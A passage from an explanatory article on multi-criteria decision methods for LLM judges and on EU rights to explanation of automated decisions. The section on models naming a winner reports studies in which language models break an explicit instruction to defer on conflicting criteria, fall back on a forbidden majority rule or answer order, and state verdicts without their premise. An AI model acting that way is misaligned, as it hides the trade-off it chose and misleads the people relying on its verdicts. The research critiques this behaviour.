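P and Q give the proportion of each group that received each score, and M is the average of P and Q. D_KL is the divergence from the previous section, calculated here with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 if the two groups have identical proportions and 1 if they have no score in common. If criterion i's distance, dᵢ, is larger than criterion j's distance, dⱼ, then i counts as 1 + 8·(dᵢ − dⱼ) times as important as j. For example, distances of 0.60 and 0.35 give a ratio of 3. AHP turns the ratios into weights, and a criterion's weight gets a minus sign if the less popular reviews scored higher on that criterion.

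This guarantees only that each reverse comparison is the reciprocal of the original, although Bang and colleagues write that it enforces consistency "by design". Three criteria with distances of 1, 0.5 and 0 would get ratios of 5, 5 and 9, but perfect consistency requires the third ratio to be 25, the product of the first two. The consistency ratio would be about 0.10, right at the usual limit. In 300 trials with the Amazon data, the highest consistency ratio was 0.039.

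On reviews not used to set the weights, the system's scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.430 with the number of helpful votes. Linear regression on the same criterion scores reached 0.376 and a small neural network 0.408, while the model's single overall score had a correlation of −0.109. The results were less favourable on the other datasets, where the neural network did marginally better on news summaries and the regression correctly classified more tweets as depressive or not (78.4 per cent, against 76.8). Still, the system's weighted sum, which anyone can read, did about as well as the uninterpretable neural network.

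The weights show how each feature affects the sum: length gets 0.47, specificity 0.18, expertise 0.17, clear sentiment −0.11 and consistency −0.07. Almost half the weight goes to a word count, which doesn't need a language model, and the paper doesn't report how well length would have done alone. A review also loses points for consistency, which few people would accept as a definition of quality. The weights reflect which features distinguish popular reviews from unpopular ones, so the method needs an outside signal such as votes, which a buyer choosing among new suppliers may not have.

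### Adding an overall judgement

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes DualJudge, a system that decides which of two answers to a question is better by combining an overall score with a calculated one. A language model gives each answer an overall score. For the calculated score, the model compares the criteria in pairs, and software works out the weights and the total.

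One version uses ordinary AHP and the other uses fuzzy AHP, which replaces each comparison with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For example, a 3 might become 2, 3 and 4. The model also outputs a confidence score for each comparison, and a score of 0.5 would halve the spread, to 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The software takes geometric means of the lowest, most likely and highest values separately, then averages the three results to get each weight.

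The final score is

S = α·S_AHP + (1 − α)·S_overall, with α = e^(−7·CR)

If the consistency ratio is 0, α is 1 and the overall score has no influence. At a ratio of 0.1, each score counts for about half. The formula treats consistent comparisons as reliable, but they may not be. The paper's introduction describes a simple average instead of this formula, so an outsider would first have to find out which one was used.

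He and colleagues tested the system on 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark that includes mathematics, programming and law, with a known better answer in each pair. These are the results for scores from 1 to 10:

| Model | Overall score alone | Combined with ordinary AHP |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

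Fuzzy AHP raised the combined result for gpt-oss-20b slightly further, to 77.6 per cent. The more accurate the model was on its own, the less the extra steps helped, and the best of the four gained nothing. Part of the weaker models' gain may also come from asking more questions. The paper doesn't report the result of averaging several overall scores, which would help test this.

Combining the two scores also makes the result harder to check. The buyer could trace the calculated part back to individual criteria, but the overall score is a single number with no breakdown.

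### What the table leaves unexplained

Even a complete table doesn't show why its criteria were chosen. Doc2AHP can link each criterion to the paragraphs it came from, but a topic that takes up many paragraphs isn't necessarily important to the decision. *Thomson* (2026) describes another system, in which people reviewed the criteria that a model had extracted for marking answers and found that 11.95 per cent needed correction. The paper recommends that anyone who generates criteria automatically report the percentage that needed correction.

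The scores need explaining too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion but didn't cite a relevant section of the law by number. Three human examiners using the same marking scheme gave it 1, 7 and 8. The first considered the missing citation decisive, while the other two gave credit for the reasoning. Three language models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, gave marks in between. A precise-looking score can therefore depend on a judgement that the criterion's name doesn't specify. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a correct calculation can still produce a verdict the intended human evaluator would reject, because that person would have scored the options differently.

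Scores can also depend on how the scale is numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a scale but kept the description of each level. After conversion back to the original numbering, the scores differed from the originals by more than two identical runs usually differ from each other. The effect was largest for GPT-4o-mini on three of the datasets.

Overlapping criteria are harder to spot because every entry can be correct. Suppose the buyer's list includes both "cost" and "affordability", with the same scores and a weight of 0.230 each. After the software rescales the weights to add up to 1, Supplier A now wins by 7.32 to 6.68, only because its low price counts twice.

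UniScore assesses each criterion separately, so it would give a duplicate criterion the same weight as the original. Regression adjusts for overlap between criteria. It gave expertise and specificity small negative weights, which Bang and colleagues regard as contrary to established knowledge about reviews. But longer reviews are probably more specific, so the negative weight may mean only that specificity adds little once the length is known. UniScore's weights look more plausible, but they could be counting the same thing twice.

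Scores can overlap even when the criteria are distinct, if a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 models on student essays and measured how strongly their scores for different qualities correlated after controlling for the essay's overall quality. The average correlation was 0.264, close to that of one group of trained human markers (0.26) and well above that of another (0 to 0.07). *When Judgment Becomes Noise* found correlations above 0.93 between criteria, but without controlling for overall quality. When correlations are that high, scores on ten criteria contain little more information than a single overall score.

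### Making the entries easier to check

One remedy is to attach evidence to every score. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that turns a marking scheme into a fixed checklist before any marking begins. Each item has a rule about what kind of evidence counts, and the system applies the same checklist and rules to every essay. The buyer could similarly see the dates of the last 20 orders next to a delivery score. Someone who disagrees with the score can check the dates, but the evidence a model cites may not be what determined its score.

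Another is to score each criterion in a separate prompt, so that the model doesn't see its other scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research by Huynh and colleagues in which this tended to bring models' scores closer to those of human markers. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three models marked chemistry answers with about the same accuracy either way. Separate prompts also can't fully remove a halo effect if the model still reads the option's whole description each time. They cost more too, since scoring 20 options on ten criteria takes 200 prompts instead of 20.

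Separate scores make a model's weaknesses easier to find. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An overall score would have hidden this difference.

People can also set the weights themselves and leave only the scoring to the model. A manager can defend ten weights much more easily than check 200 scores, and if someone objects to a weight, the software can immediately show whether changing it would alter the result. But the model's use of the scale affects how much each criterion counts. Bang and colleagues note that models tend to give scores near the middle. If a model gives every supplier a 6 or a 7 for quality but uses the whole range from 1 to 10 for cost, two suppliers can differ by at most 0.65 points on quality but by up to 2.07 on cost, even though quality has a weight of 0.648 and cost only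 0.230. The manager should therefore see the range of scores before setting the weights, as in swing weighting.

### When the overall judgement is better

Splitting a judgement into parts can make it less accurate. In the legal study, most results with AHP were worse than those without it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested how accurately four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, could decide how well a reference text supports an answer. On one dataset, judging the whole answer was more accurate than splitting it into separate claims, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points. The difference came mainly from answers with only partial support. On another dataset, splitting was at least as accurate for every model.

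A more general objection is that a good judgement may not be a sum of separate judgements. In the first section's example, the value of quick delivery depends on how often the parts break. Adding interactions or if-then rules can deal with exceptions that people can name, but some expertise may consist of exceptions that nobody has written down.

The objection is strongest where the right answers eventually become known. A company that can compare a model's past judgements with what happened can measure its accuracy, and might reasonably accept an opaque method that is right more often. Many choices between suppliers or job candidates cannot be tested this way, because nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out. People then can't tell an overall judgement based on expertise from one based on the order in which the options were listed, whereas a table at least gives them specific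 numbers to dispute.

The buyer could also obtain both the model's overall judgement and the calculated result, and keep them separate instead of combining them as DualJudge does, because averaging them would hide any disagreement. If the overall judgement favours A and the calculation favours B, the buyer can look for a missing criterion, a wrong score or an exception that the sum cannot represent.

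## What if the criteria and weights do not settle the ranking?

Supplier B beat Supplier A by 0.13 points when quality had a weight of 0.648. With the ratio of the cost and delivery weights unchanged, B wins only if quality's weight is above about 0.623. The buyer's answers were not that precise. If the buyer had said quality was twice as important as cost, instead of three times, quality's weight would have been 0.595 and A would have won.

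Sensitivity analysis means varying an input to see whether the result changes, and the value at which the winner changes is called a switch point, or switching value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on each. With the other two weights kept in proportion, A also takes the lead if the weight on cost rises from 0.230 to about 0.255, or the weight on delivery from 0.122 to about 0.176. The result is therefore much less sensitive to delivery than to quality.

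Suppose the buyer can say only that quality deserves a weight between 0.55 and 0.75. B's lead then ranges from −0.39 to +0.67, so the buyer's criteria and weights don't justify choosing one supplier over the other.

Checking one weight at a time can also be falsely reassuring. With weights of 0.625 for quality, 0.254 for cost and 0.121 for delivery, no weight has reached its switch point, but A wins by 0.008.

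### Testing every admissible weighting

A safer test covers all the admissible weights at once, meaning every weighting that the declared instructions or stakeholders allow. Call this set W. It might contain all weights that add up to 1, give quality between 0.55 and 0.75, give cost at least as much as delivery, and give delivery at least 0.05. The buyer then needs two numbers:

lowest lead = min over w in W of Σⱼ wⱼ·( s(B, j) − s(A, j) )

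highest lead = max over w in W of Σⱼ wⱼ·( s(B, j) − s(A, j) )

Each is a linear program, a standard problem in which software finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under conditions such as these. Here the lowest lead is −0.60, with weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The highest is +0.75, with weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. If both numbers were positive, B would win under every admissible weighting, and if both were negative, A would. Since the signs differ, the buyer cannot yet justify naming a winner. Robust optimisation, which the healthcare study used, also considers a range of weights, but it always selects an option.

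Written instructions usually leave the ranking even less settled. Under "Quality matters most, and cost matters more than delivery", B's lead can be anywhere from about −1.33 to +2, so B could win or lose. A language model that receives this instruction and chooses B must have relied on something else to settle the trade-off.

The test can still settle some comparisons. The third supplier from the section on human experts scored 7 for quality, 9 for cost and 8 for delivery. It dominates A, so that comparison needs no weights. Its lead over B ranges from 0 to 1.15 under the buyer's conditions. The two tie at one corner of W, so the third supplier counts as the winner only if the rule does not require a strict lead.

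The idea comes from robust ordinal regression, which Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński developed in *Ordinal regression revisited* (2008) for people who find it easier to compare a few options than to state weights. The decision maker compares some options they know well, and the method uses every additive value function that agrees with those comparisons. An additive value function gives each criterion its own scale of value and adds up the results, so choosing one involves more than choosing weights. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines one option as necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under all of these functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one.

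Suppose the buyer once chose a supplier that scored 9 for quality, 1 for cost and 4 for delivery over one that scored 5, 10 and 8. The buyer gave up 9 points on cost and 4 on delivery to gain 4 on quality. Choosing B over A gains half as much quality, but loses half as much on delivery and less than half as much on cost. If the scores stay fixed and only the weights vary, any weights that support the old choice must therefore also favour B. Adding the old choice to the buyer's conditions changes B's lead to between 0.10 and 0.75, without the buyer having to state any new weights.

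Greco and colleagues point out that each new comparison, unless dominance already settles it, adds to the necessary preferences and removes some of the possible ones, so the two sets converge. With many options, some pairs will usually stay unresolved, and a single ranking would hide which ones. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) proposes showing people a small set of value functions that together reproduce every necessary preference and every unresolved pair.

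### Models that name a winner anyway

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, by Pan, Xia and colleagues, applies this test to language models that compare two answers to a question. When the declared criteria do not settle which answer is better, a model may still pick a winner without stating the extra trade-off it used. The researchers call this silent value completion. The term describes the verdict, not the model's reasoning or intentions.

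To measure it, they built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as adding numbers and converting units. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program checks all five, so there is no doubt about the scores. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes both required facts but is too long, and the other is short but leaves one out. Neither answer dominates the other, and the instructions don't specify whether completeness matters more than brevity.

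In the main test, the models didn't see the answers at all. They received a list showing, for each unnamed criterion, whether A was better, B was better or the two were equal. The prompt told them to name a winner only if one answer dominated, and to reply "underdetermined" if each was better on something. It explicitly forbade them to invent weights or priorities, or to go by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models, without reasoning before they answered, handled all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 exact ties correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they often named a winner:

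| Model | Named a winner | Chose the same answer after A and B were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0 pairs |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 pairs |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 pairs |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 pairs |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 pairs |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 pairs |

All 577 choices that stayed the same when the answers were swapped went to the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the majority rule the prompt had forbidden. But most of the unsupported choices changed with the order. GLM-4-9B, which did worst, picked the first answer in both orders on 766 pairs. The list also left out the names of the criteria, so a model that picked a winner had little to go on except counting and position. The result shows that these models can fail to follow a clear instruction to defer, but it is little evidence of how they would trade correctness against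 brevity.

Models that reasoned first did far better. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B on every possible pattern of five criteria, in both orders and three formats. With reasoning switched on, the models named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements and got all 3,402 other cases right. One error came from overlooking an entry. In the other, EXAONE identified a conflict of four criteria to one but still named the majority winner.

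With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B named an unsupported winner 79 per cent of the time when the comparisons came as a list of words, 28 per cent when they came as plus and minus signs, and 8 per cent when they came as a table.

Few people who ask a model for a decision tell it to defer. When the researchers simply asked the six original models which answer was better overall, showing them the full text and allowing a tie, the models named a winner in 97 to 100 per cent of 849 conflicts. Naming a winner broke no instruction, but someone who sees only the verdict can't tell a conflict from a clear win.

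### A frontier model with no rule

Pan and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, with reasoning, the text of the answers for 200 of the conflicts, each in both orders. When the prompt contained the rule about deferring, the model followed it all 400 times. Qwen3.8-27B, also with reasoning, broke the rule 31 times, and Qwen3-8B broke it 84 times.

The researchers then removed the rule and asked GPT-6.1-sol to compare the answers on each criterion and give an overall assessment. It could explain itself or reply "underdetermined". It named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, although its own comparisons showed a conflict every time. In 52 of these it stated the premise behind its choice, for instance that one answer met more criteria. In 119, or 29.8 per cent of all 400 cases, it gave no premise. The remaining five were ambiguous.

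That figure depends partly on the prompt, which allowed an explanation but didn't require one. In 52 of the 119 cases, the model returned only its comparisons and the verdict, and it might have given a reason if asked. In the other 67, it added text that only described the criteria or stated a preference for one answer.

The model stated its premise more often when the answers were realistic. The researchers asked GPT-6.1-sol to assess the helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness of 73 pairs of answers from MultiPref, a collection of human judgements of chatbot answers. It named a winner in 36 cases where its own comparisons conflicted, and stated a premise in 29 of them. The 29.8 per cent is therefore better evidence that a frontier model can omit its premise than of how often it does so in ordinary use.

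The choices on TradeoffBench were easy to predict. When each answer was better on one criterion, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in only 5 per cent of cases. It did so in 66 per cent of cases when the criteria split two to one, and in 96 per cent when they split four to one. When it named a winner in an uneven split, it always chose the answer that was better on more criteria.

Counting how many criteria each supplier wins amounts to giving the criteria equal weights, and it makes the result depend on how someone wrote the list. If supplier A beats supplier B on cost and delivery but loses on quality, A wins by two criteria to one. But if the buyer divides quality into durability, precision and finish, and B is better on all three, B wins by three to two, even though neither supplier has changed.

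### Support, an added premise and the person's own choice

Pan and colleagues recommend three separate checks on any verdict. One is whether the declared criteria and weights support the verdict, which the two linear programs can determine. In the supplier example, the criteria and weights don't support either choice.

Another concerns any premise that somebody added to reach a decision. The buyer might decide that quality should have a weight of at least 0.70, which narrows W and gives B a lead of between 0.30 and 0.75. B is then a legitimate winner, provided the record shows that the new limit decided it. Any limit above 0.65 would also have made B the winner. The premise adds enough to rule out the buyer's original weight of 0.648.

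It remains to check whether the verdict matches what the intended person would have chosen. The researchers tested this without a language model. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers on the three criteria and also said which was better overall. A program picked a winner only when one answer dominated the other. When it used a person's own comparisons, its pick contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6 per cent. When it used the average of the other three people's comparisons, its pick contradicted the person's choice in 780 of the same cases, or 28.8 per cent.

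The program applied the same rule correctly both times, so the difference comes entirely from whose scores it used. Averaging didn't cause the gap, because it remained when the program used the scores of just one other person. In that slightly smaller set, the program contradicted 29.9 per cent of choices, against 0.55 per cent with the chooser's own scores. The 0.6 per cent may understate how often the rule fails, since people who already prefer an answer may rate it higher on every criterion. But the gap is still a reason for caution when a language model fills in the scores, because those aren't the chooser's own either.

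GPT-6.1-sol made this kind of error even when the prompt told it to defer if criteria conflicted. The test used 23 MultiPref pairs where the criteria conflicted and all four people agreed which answer was better on each criterion. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies. In all 16 it had followed the rule, but its own comparisons showed no conflict. The three open models named a winner in more than half of their valid replies.

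### Adding an option can reverse the others

Even with exact weights, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are on the list. In the first section, for example, adding a third supplier put A ahead of B. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option can change the order of the original ones in the analytic hierarchy process.

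The suppliers can show how a copy does this. If we turn the buyer's scores into shares, as the original form of AHP does, B wins by 0.505 to 0.495. Now suppose a second supplier exactly like B makes an offer:

| | Quality share | Cost share | Delivery share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.273 | 0.474 | 0.400 | 0.3345 |
| Supplier B | 0.364 | 0.263 | 0.300 | 0.3328 |
| Copy of B | 0.364 | 0.263 | 0.300 | 0.3328 |

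A has moved into first place, although A, B and the weights have not changed. The copy is strong on quality and expensive, so it takes a large share of the quality score and a small share of the cost score. This shrinks B's advantage on quality by more than it shrinks A's advantage on cost.

Saaty and Vargas replied that such reversals can be reasonable, since a new option may change the context of the decision. For example, a buyer who learns that several firms can match B's quality may decide that B's quality is nothing special. But the buyer should then change the weights on purpose, whereas here the arithmetic changed them without the buyer noticing. The critic James Dyer saw many reversals as violating the basic principle that the choice between two options should not depend on an irrelevant third.

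Saaty and Vargas also proposed the "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion. B then beats A by 0.867 to 0.838, with or without the copy. But the ideal mode doesn't prevent every reversal. Adding a supplier that scores 10 for quality and 1 for both cost and delivery puts A ahead of B by 0.741 to 0.738, even though the new supplier comes last. The fixed scales described in the first section would prevent this reversal.

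Mazurek and Calvo found another kind of reversal in a NASA manual, which describes how astronauts compared 20 features of a space habitat in pairs. The astronauts said only which feature was more important, or that the two were equal. NASA counted "more important" as a ratio of 2 and calculated the weights with AHP. When Mazurek and Calvo changed the ratio to 6 for the first six features, the table in the living area overtook trash removal in the ranking, even though every preference kept its direction.

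The two features were almost tied to begin with, at 0.1615 and 0.1632. Each won two comparisons, lost two and tied one, and the geometric mean method gives them equal weights whatever number "more important" stands for. Raising that number also magnifies the contradictions among the judgements, with the consistency ratio going from 0.08 for a 2 to about 0.63 for a 6. The order changes somewhere between 3 and 4, when the ratio is already above the usual limit of 0.1, so an analyst following Saaty's advice would have gone back to the astronauts first.

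This matters for language models because Yang and colleagues' method for weighting criteria also records every preference as one fixed ratio. Users of such a method can try several ratios to see whether the ranking changes. A buyer who asks a model directly for a ranking can run a similar check by adding a copy of one supplier, or a clearly worse supplier, and asking again.

### The same table, different methods

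Fixing the list of options still leaves the choice of method. Here are the two suppliers again, with the buyer's original scores:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B |
| TOPSIS | B |
| Better on more criteria | A |
| Better worst score | A |
| ELECTRE, with the thresholds used earlier | Unranked |

A's worst score is 6 and B's is 5, so a buyer who wants no serious weakness would choose A. None of these methods is wrong, but they differ in how far they let a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another, and the buyer can't work out from the scores how far that should go. A model that picks a method without saying so has therefore added a premise, just as it would by picking a weight.

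Changing the method doesn't reliably avoid rank reversal. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some form of it affects virtually every method, and specialists still disagree about how much it matters.

In practice, different methods often produce similar rankings. *Assessing Climate Transition Risks in the Colombian Processed Food Sector* (2024) found that the rankings from several methods were highly correlated. Nguyen, Pham and Vu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods*, ranked 30 Vietnamese banks on six criteria with four methods. They recommend FUCA and CURLI, whose rankings had correlations of 0.9996 and 0.9984 with those of CAMELS, an established rating system for banks.

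CAMELS uses the same six criteria, so a close match shows that a method reproduces an existing way of combining them, but not that this way is right. The correlation can also be high when the rankings differ in an important place. With 30 banks, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.9996, whether they are 14th and 15th, where the swap hardly matters, or the top two, where it changes the winner.

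A language model's commentary may not help much here. *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model* (2024) presents pyDecision, a software library that runs many methods on the same data and has a language model discuss the results. The model was asked whether the rankings differed. It replied that they did, and that some methods may give certain criteria more weight or use the decision maker's preferences more directly. This is true of methods in general, but the user still can't see which assumption changed which option's rank.

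### When someone has to choose

Declining to name a winner has drawbacks. If the buyer's factory needs parts next week, putting off the decision means staying with the present supplier or stopping production, and either could be worse than choosing A or B. Someone who sets very wide limits on the weights will also put off almost every decision in which no option dominates.

Pan and colleagues estimated the gains and losses from deciding more cases. They used HUMAINE, a set of human comparisons of language models with scores on four criteria: task performance, communication, interaction, and trust and safety. People had also named an overall winner. Dominance alone decided 78.0 per cent of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then required each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40. If one model is better on three criteria and worse on the fourth, the fourth can have a weight of at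 most 0.40 against 0.60 for the others, so the model that is better on three wins. This raised the share of decided cases to 80.5 per cent.

Equal weights decided 87.8 per cent. The table gives the disagreement with people's overall choices in the cases that each step added (the last row follows from the paper's totals):

| Basis for the decision | Cases with a human winner | Disagreed with the person |
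|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Weights between 0.20 and 0.40 | 723 more | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 2,002 more | 13.1% |

Equal weights therefore agreed with the person's choice about 87 per cent of the time, even in cases that the declared limits did not settle. For a low-stakes choice, that may be much better than no answer. But these figures use people's own scores, and the MultiPref result suggests that a model's scores would agree with the person's choice less often.

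The open cases are also good candidates for human review. Equal weights produced 26,710 verdicts, and the 2,222 that fell outside the declared limits contained 54 per cent of all the disagreements. A firm could have people review that 8 per cent and accept the rest without review. A statistical model trained to predict errors did about equally well with the same number of reviews, but it needed past cases with known answers.

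Asking the decision maker for more comparisons, as robust ordinal regression does, worked less well. The researchers took up to four earlier choices from each of 80 people in MultiPref and used them to limit the weights. This decided 110 more cases. The person had a clear preference in 106 of them, and the method contradicted it in 16 (15 per cent). Two people's choices didn't fit any admissible weighting. With up to eight choices each, four people's choices didn't fit, and the method decided only 98 more cases. Greco and colleagues' argument that the necessary and possible preferences converge assumes that some additive value function can fit the person's answers, which was not true for a few of these people.

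Whoever sets the limits can also control the result. If the buyer already prefers B, a minimum of 0.66 for quality looks like a modest policy but guarantees that B wins. The buyer could avoid this by agreeing the limits with colleagues who don't know which supplier has which score. The colleagues would still need to know the best and worst score on each criterion for swing weighting.

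## What explanation do high-stakes decisions require?

A manufacturer that picks the wrong supplier mostly harms itself. But an employer or lender that ranks people may have to justify the result to someone it turned down, the official who approves the ranking, and an auditor who inspects it later. They know different things and can correct different mistakes, so they need different explanations.

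Suppose a city council is hiring a housing officer and can interview four people. A language model scores each application from 0 to 10 on three criteria, and ordinary software applies weights that the council set in advance:

| | Experience | Casework test | Qualifications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Fourth place | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Fifth place | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.4 |
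| Ninth place | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5.8 |

The applicant in ninth place wants to know whether the council got something wrong about her. She can see from the weights that experience makes up half the total, but not why she got a 4 for it. Perhaps the model counted her two years in a council office but missed her three years of casework at a charity, where her job title was "volunteer coordinator". She would notice that mistake if she could see which jobs the score was based on. With a 6 for experience, her total would be 6.8 and she would get an interview.

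The official has to approve the whole shortlist and needs to know where small changes could alter the ranking. The fourth and fifth candidates are 0.1 points apart, and moving just over 0.03 of the weight from experience to the test would reverse them. The official should see the evidence behind those two candidates' scores, and should know who chose the weights and whether they had already seen the scores. The official also needs the authority to change the order.

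An auditor looks for patterns across many applications. If the model regularly overlooks charity work, each low score may still look reasonable on its own. To find the pattern, the auditor needs the stored applications, prompts, scores and weights, and a way to rerun the same version of the model with one detail changed, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with names in their freelancer experiment.

### When is a decision automated?

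In the European Union, the applicant's right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the regulation in two cases about credit scores: *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract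 and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences, at least for decisions that Article 22 covers. Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a credit agency could argue that it only supplies a number and that a bank or phone company makes the decision.

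The SCHUFA ruling ruled out much of that argument. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will make their payments as agreed. According to the passage that the law firm Michalsons reproduces, producing such a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

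An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. The ruling concerned credit scores that one company passes to another, so extending it to a council that runs its own ranking would need further argument. But if the official approves every shortlist unchanged, the council will struggle to show that a person made the decision. If the official rereads applications and often changes the order, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, so the applicant may have no right to information under Article 15(1)(h).

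### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Dun & Bradstreet case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

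CK had therefore received a statement of the weights that didn't fit the result. Language models can also report weights that don't match their choices, but in this case a company was explaining its own scoring system.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that its methods were a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still sent CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that it had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

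- the personal data the agency had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have put her data into the formula to see whether it gave her score, and other people's scores would have shown whether the agency really used that rule.

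The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law required this much. In February 2025, the CJEU answered that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges called this a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one, the agency would have to explain the difference.

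### Disclosing a formula

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It held that an organisation can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The organisation also can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. The court did not forbid disclosure of the formula, but it cited official guidelines that don't necessarily require an organisation to reveal the full algorithm.

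The council's formula is hardly complex:

total = 0.5 × experience + 0.3 × test + 0.2 × qualifications

The aggregation formula would be easy to send to the applicant, and she would understand it, but it shows only how the scores were combined. The mistake happened earlier, when the language model scored her five years of work as a 4, and no formula that a person could read describes that step.

Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a letter from Austria's data protection authority, also suggests that the formula would not be enough. Twelve days after the ruling, the authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that a general description of how credit scoring works would probably not be enough. The information has to address the person's own case, and a company that fails to provide it can be fined. The letter concerns credit scoring in Austria, but the same reasoning applies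 to a list of weights, which is identical for every applicant and so does not by itself explain an individual applicant's result.

### Showing how different data would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could also find it sufficient to explain such an assessment by telling CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release about the ruling, says this "could in particular be appropriate", so it is one acceptable method and not a general duty.

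For the council's applicant, the weights and scores provide part of the answer. Software can calculate that she needed at least 5.4 for experience to tie for fourth place, and that a perfect score on either the test or qualifications would have raised her overall score only to 6.4. Experience was therefore the only criterion on which a higher score alone could have got her an interview.

But the judges referred to changes in personal data, and the applicant's personal data are her jobs and dates, not a score of 4. To find out which change would have raised the score, the council has to edit the application and have the model score it again, several times if its answers vary. If the score rises to 6 when the council changes only the charity job's title and keeps the description of her duties, the applicant has grounds for a complaint, because the model reacted to the title and not to the work.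 If the score rises only when the council adds three more years of employment, she learns something about the job's requirements instead.

The council could ask the model what would have changed the outcome, but the answer might be merely plausible, like ChatGPT's suggested improvements to the Fiat in the car study. A claim about how different data would change the outcome is trustworthy only if somebody has changed the data and recorded the result.

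An applicant can learn from an accurate statement of this kind what would have changed the outcome, but not whether experience deserved half the weight. In a competition, the statement also depends on the other candidates, since a weaker person in fourth place would have lowered the total she needed. When a lender uses a fixed minimum score, the total needed doesn't depend on other applicants.

### Trade secrets and inspection

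Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a country can't impose such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

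An applicant may therefore receive less information than the people who inspect the system. The council could tell her that the last interview place went to someone with 6.5 points, without revealing that person's identity or scores on each criterion. A data protection authority could examine the whole table, since Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its tasks. It could then use many people's scores to run the kind of check the expert proposed for CK.

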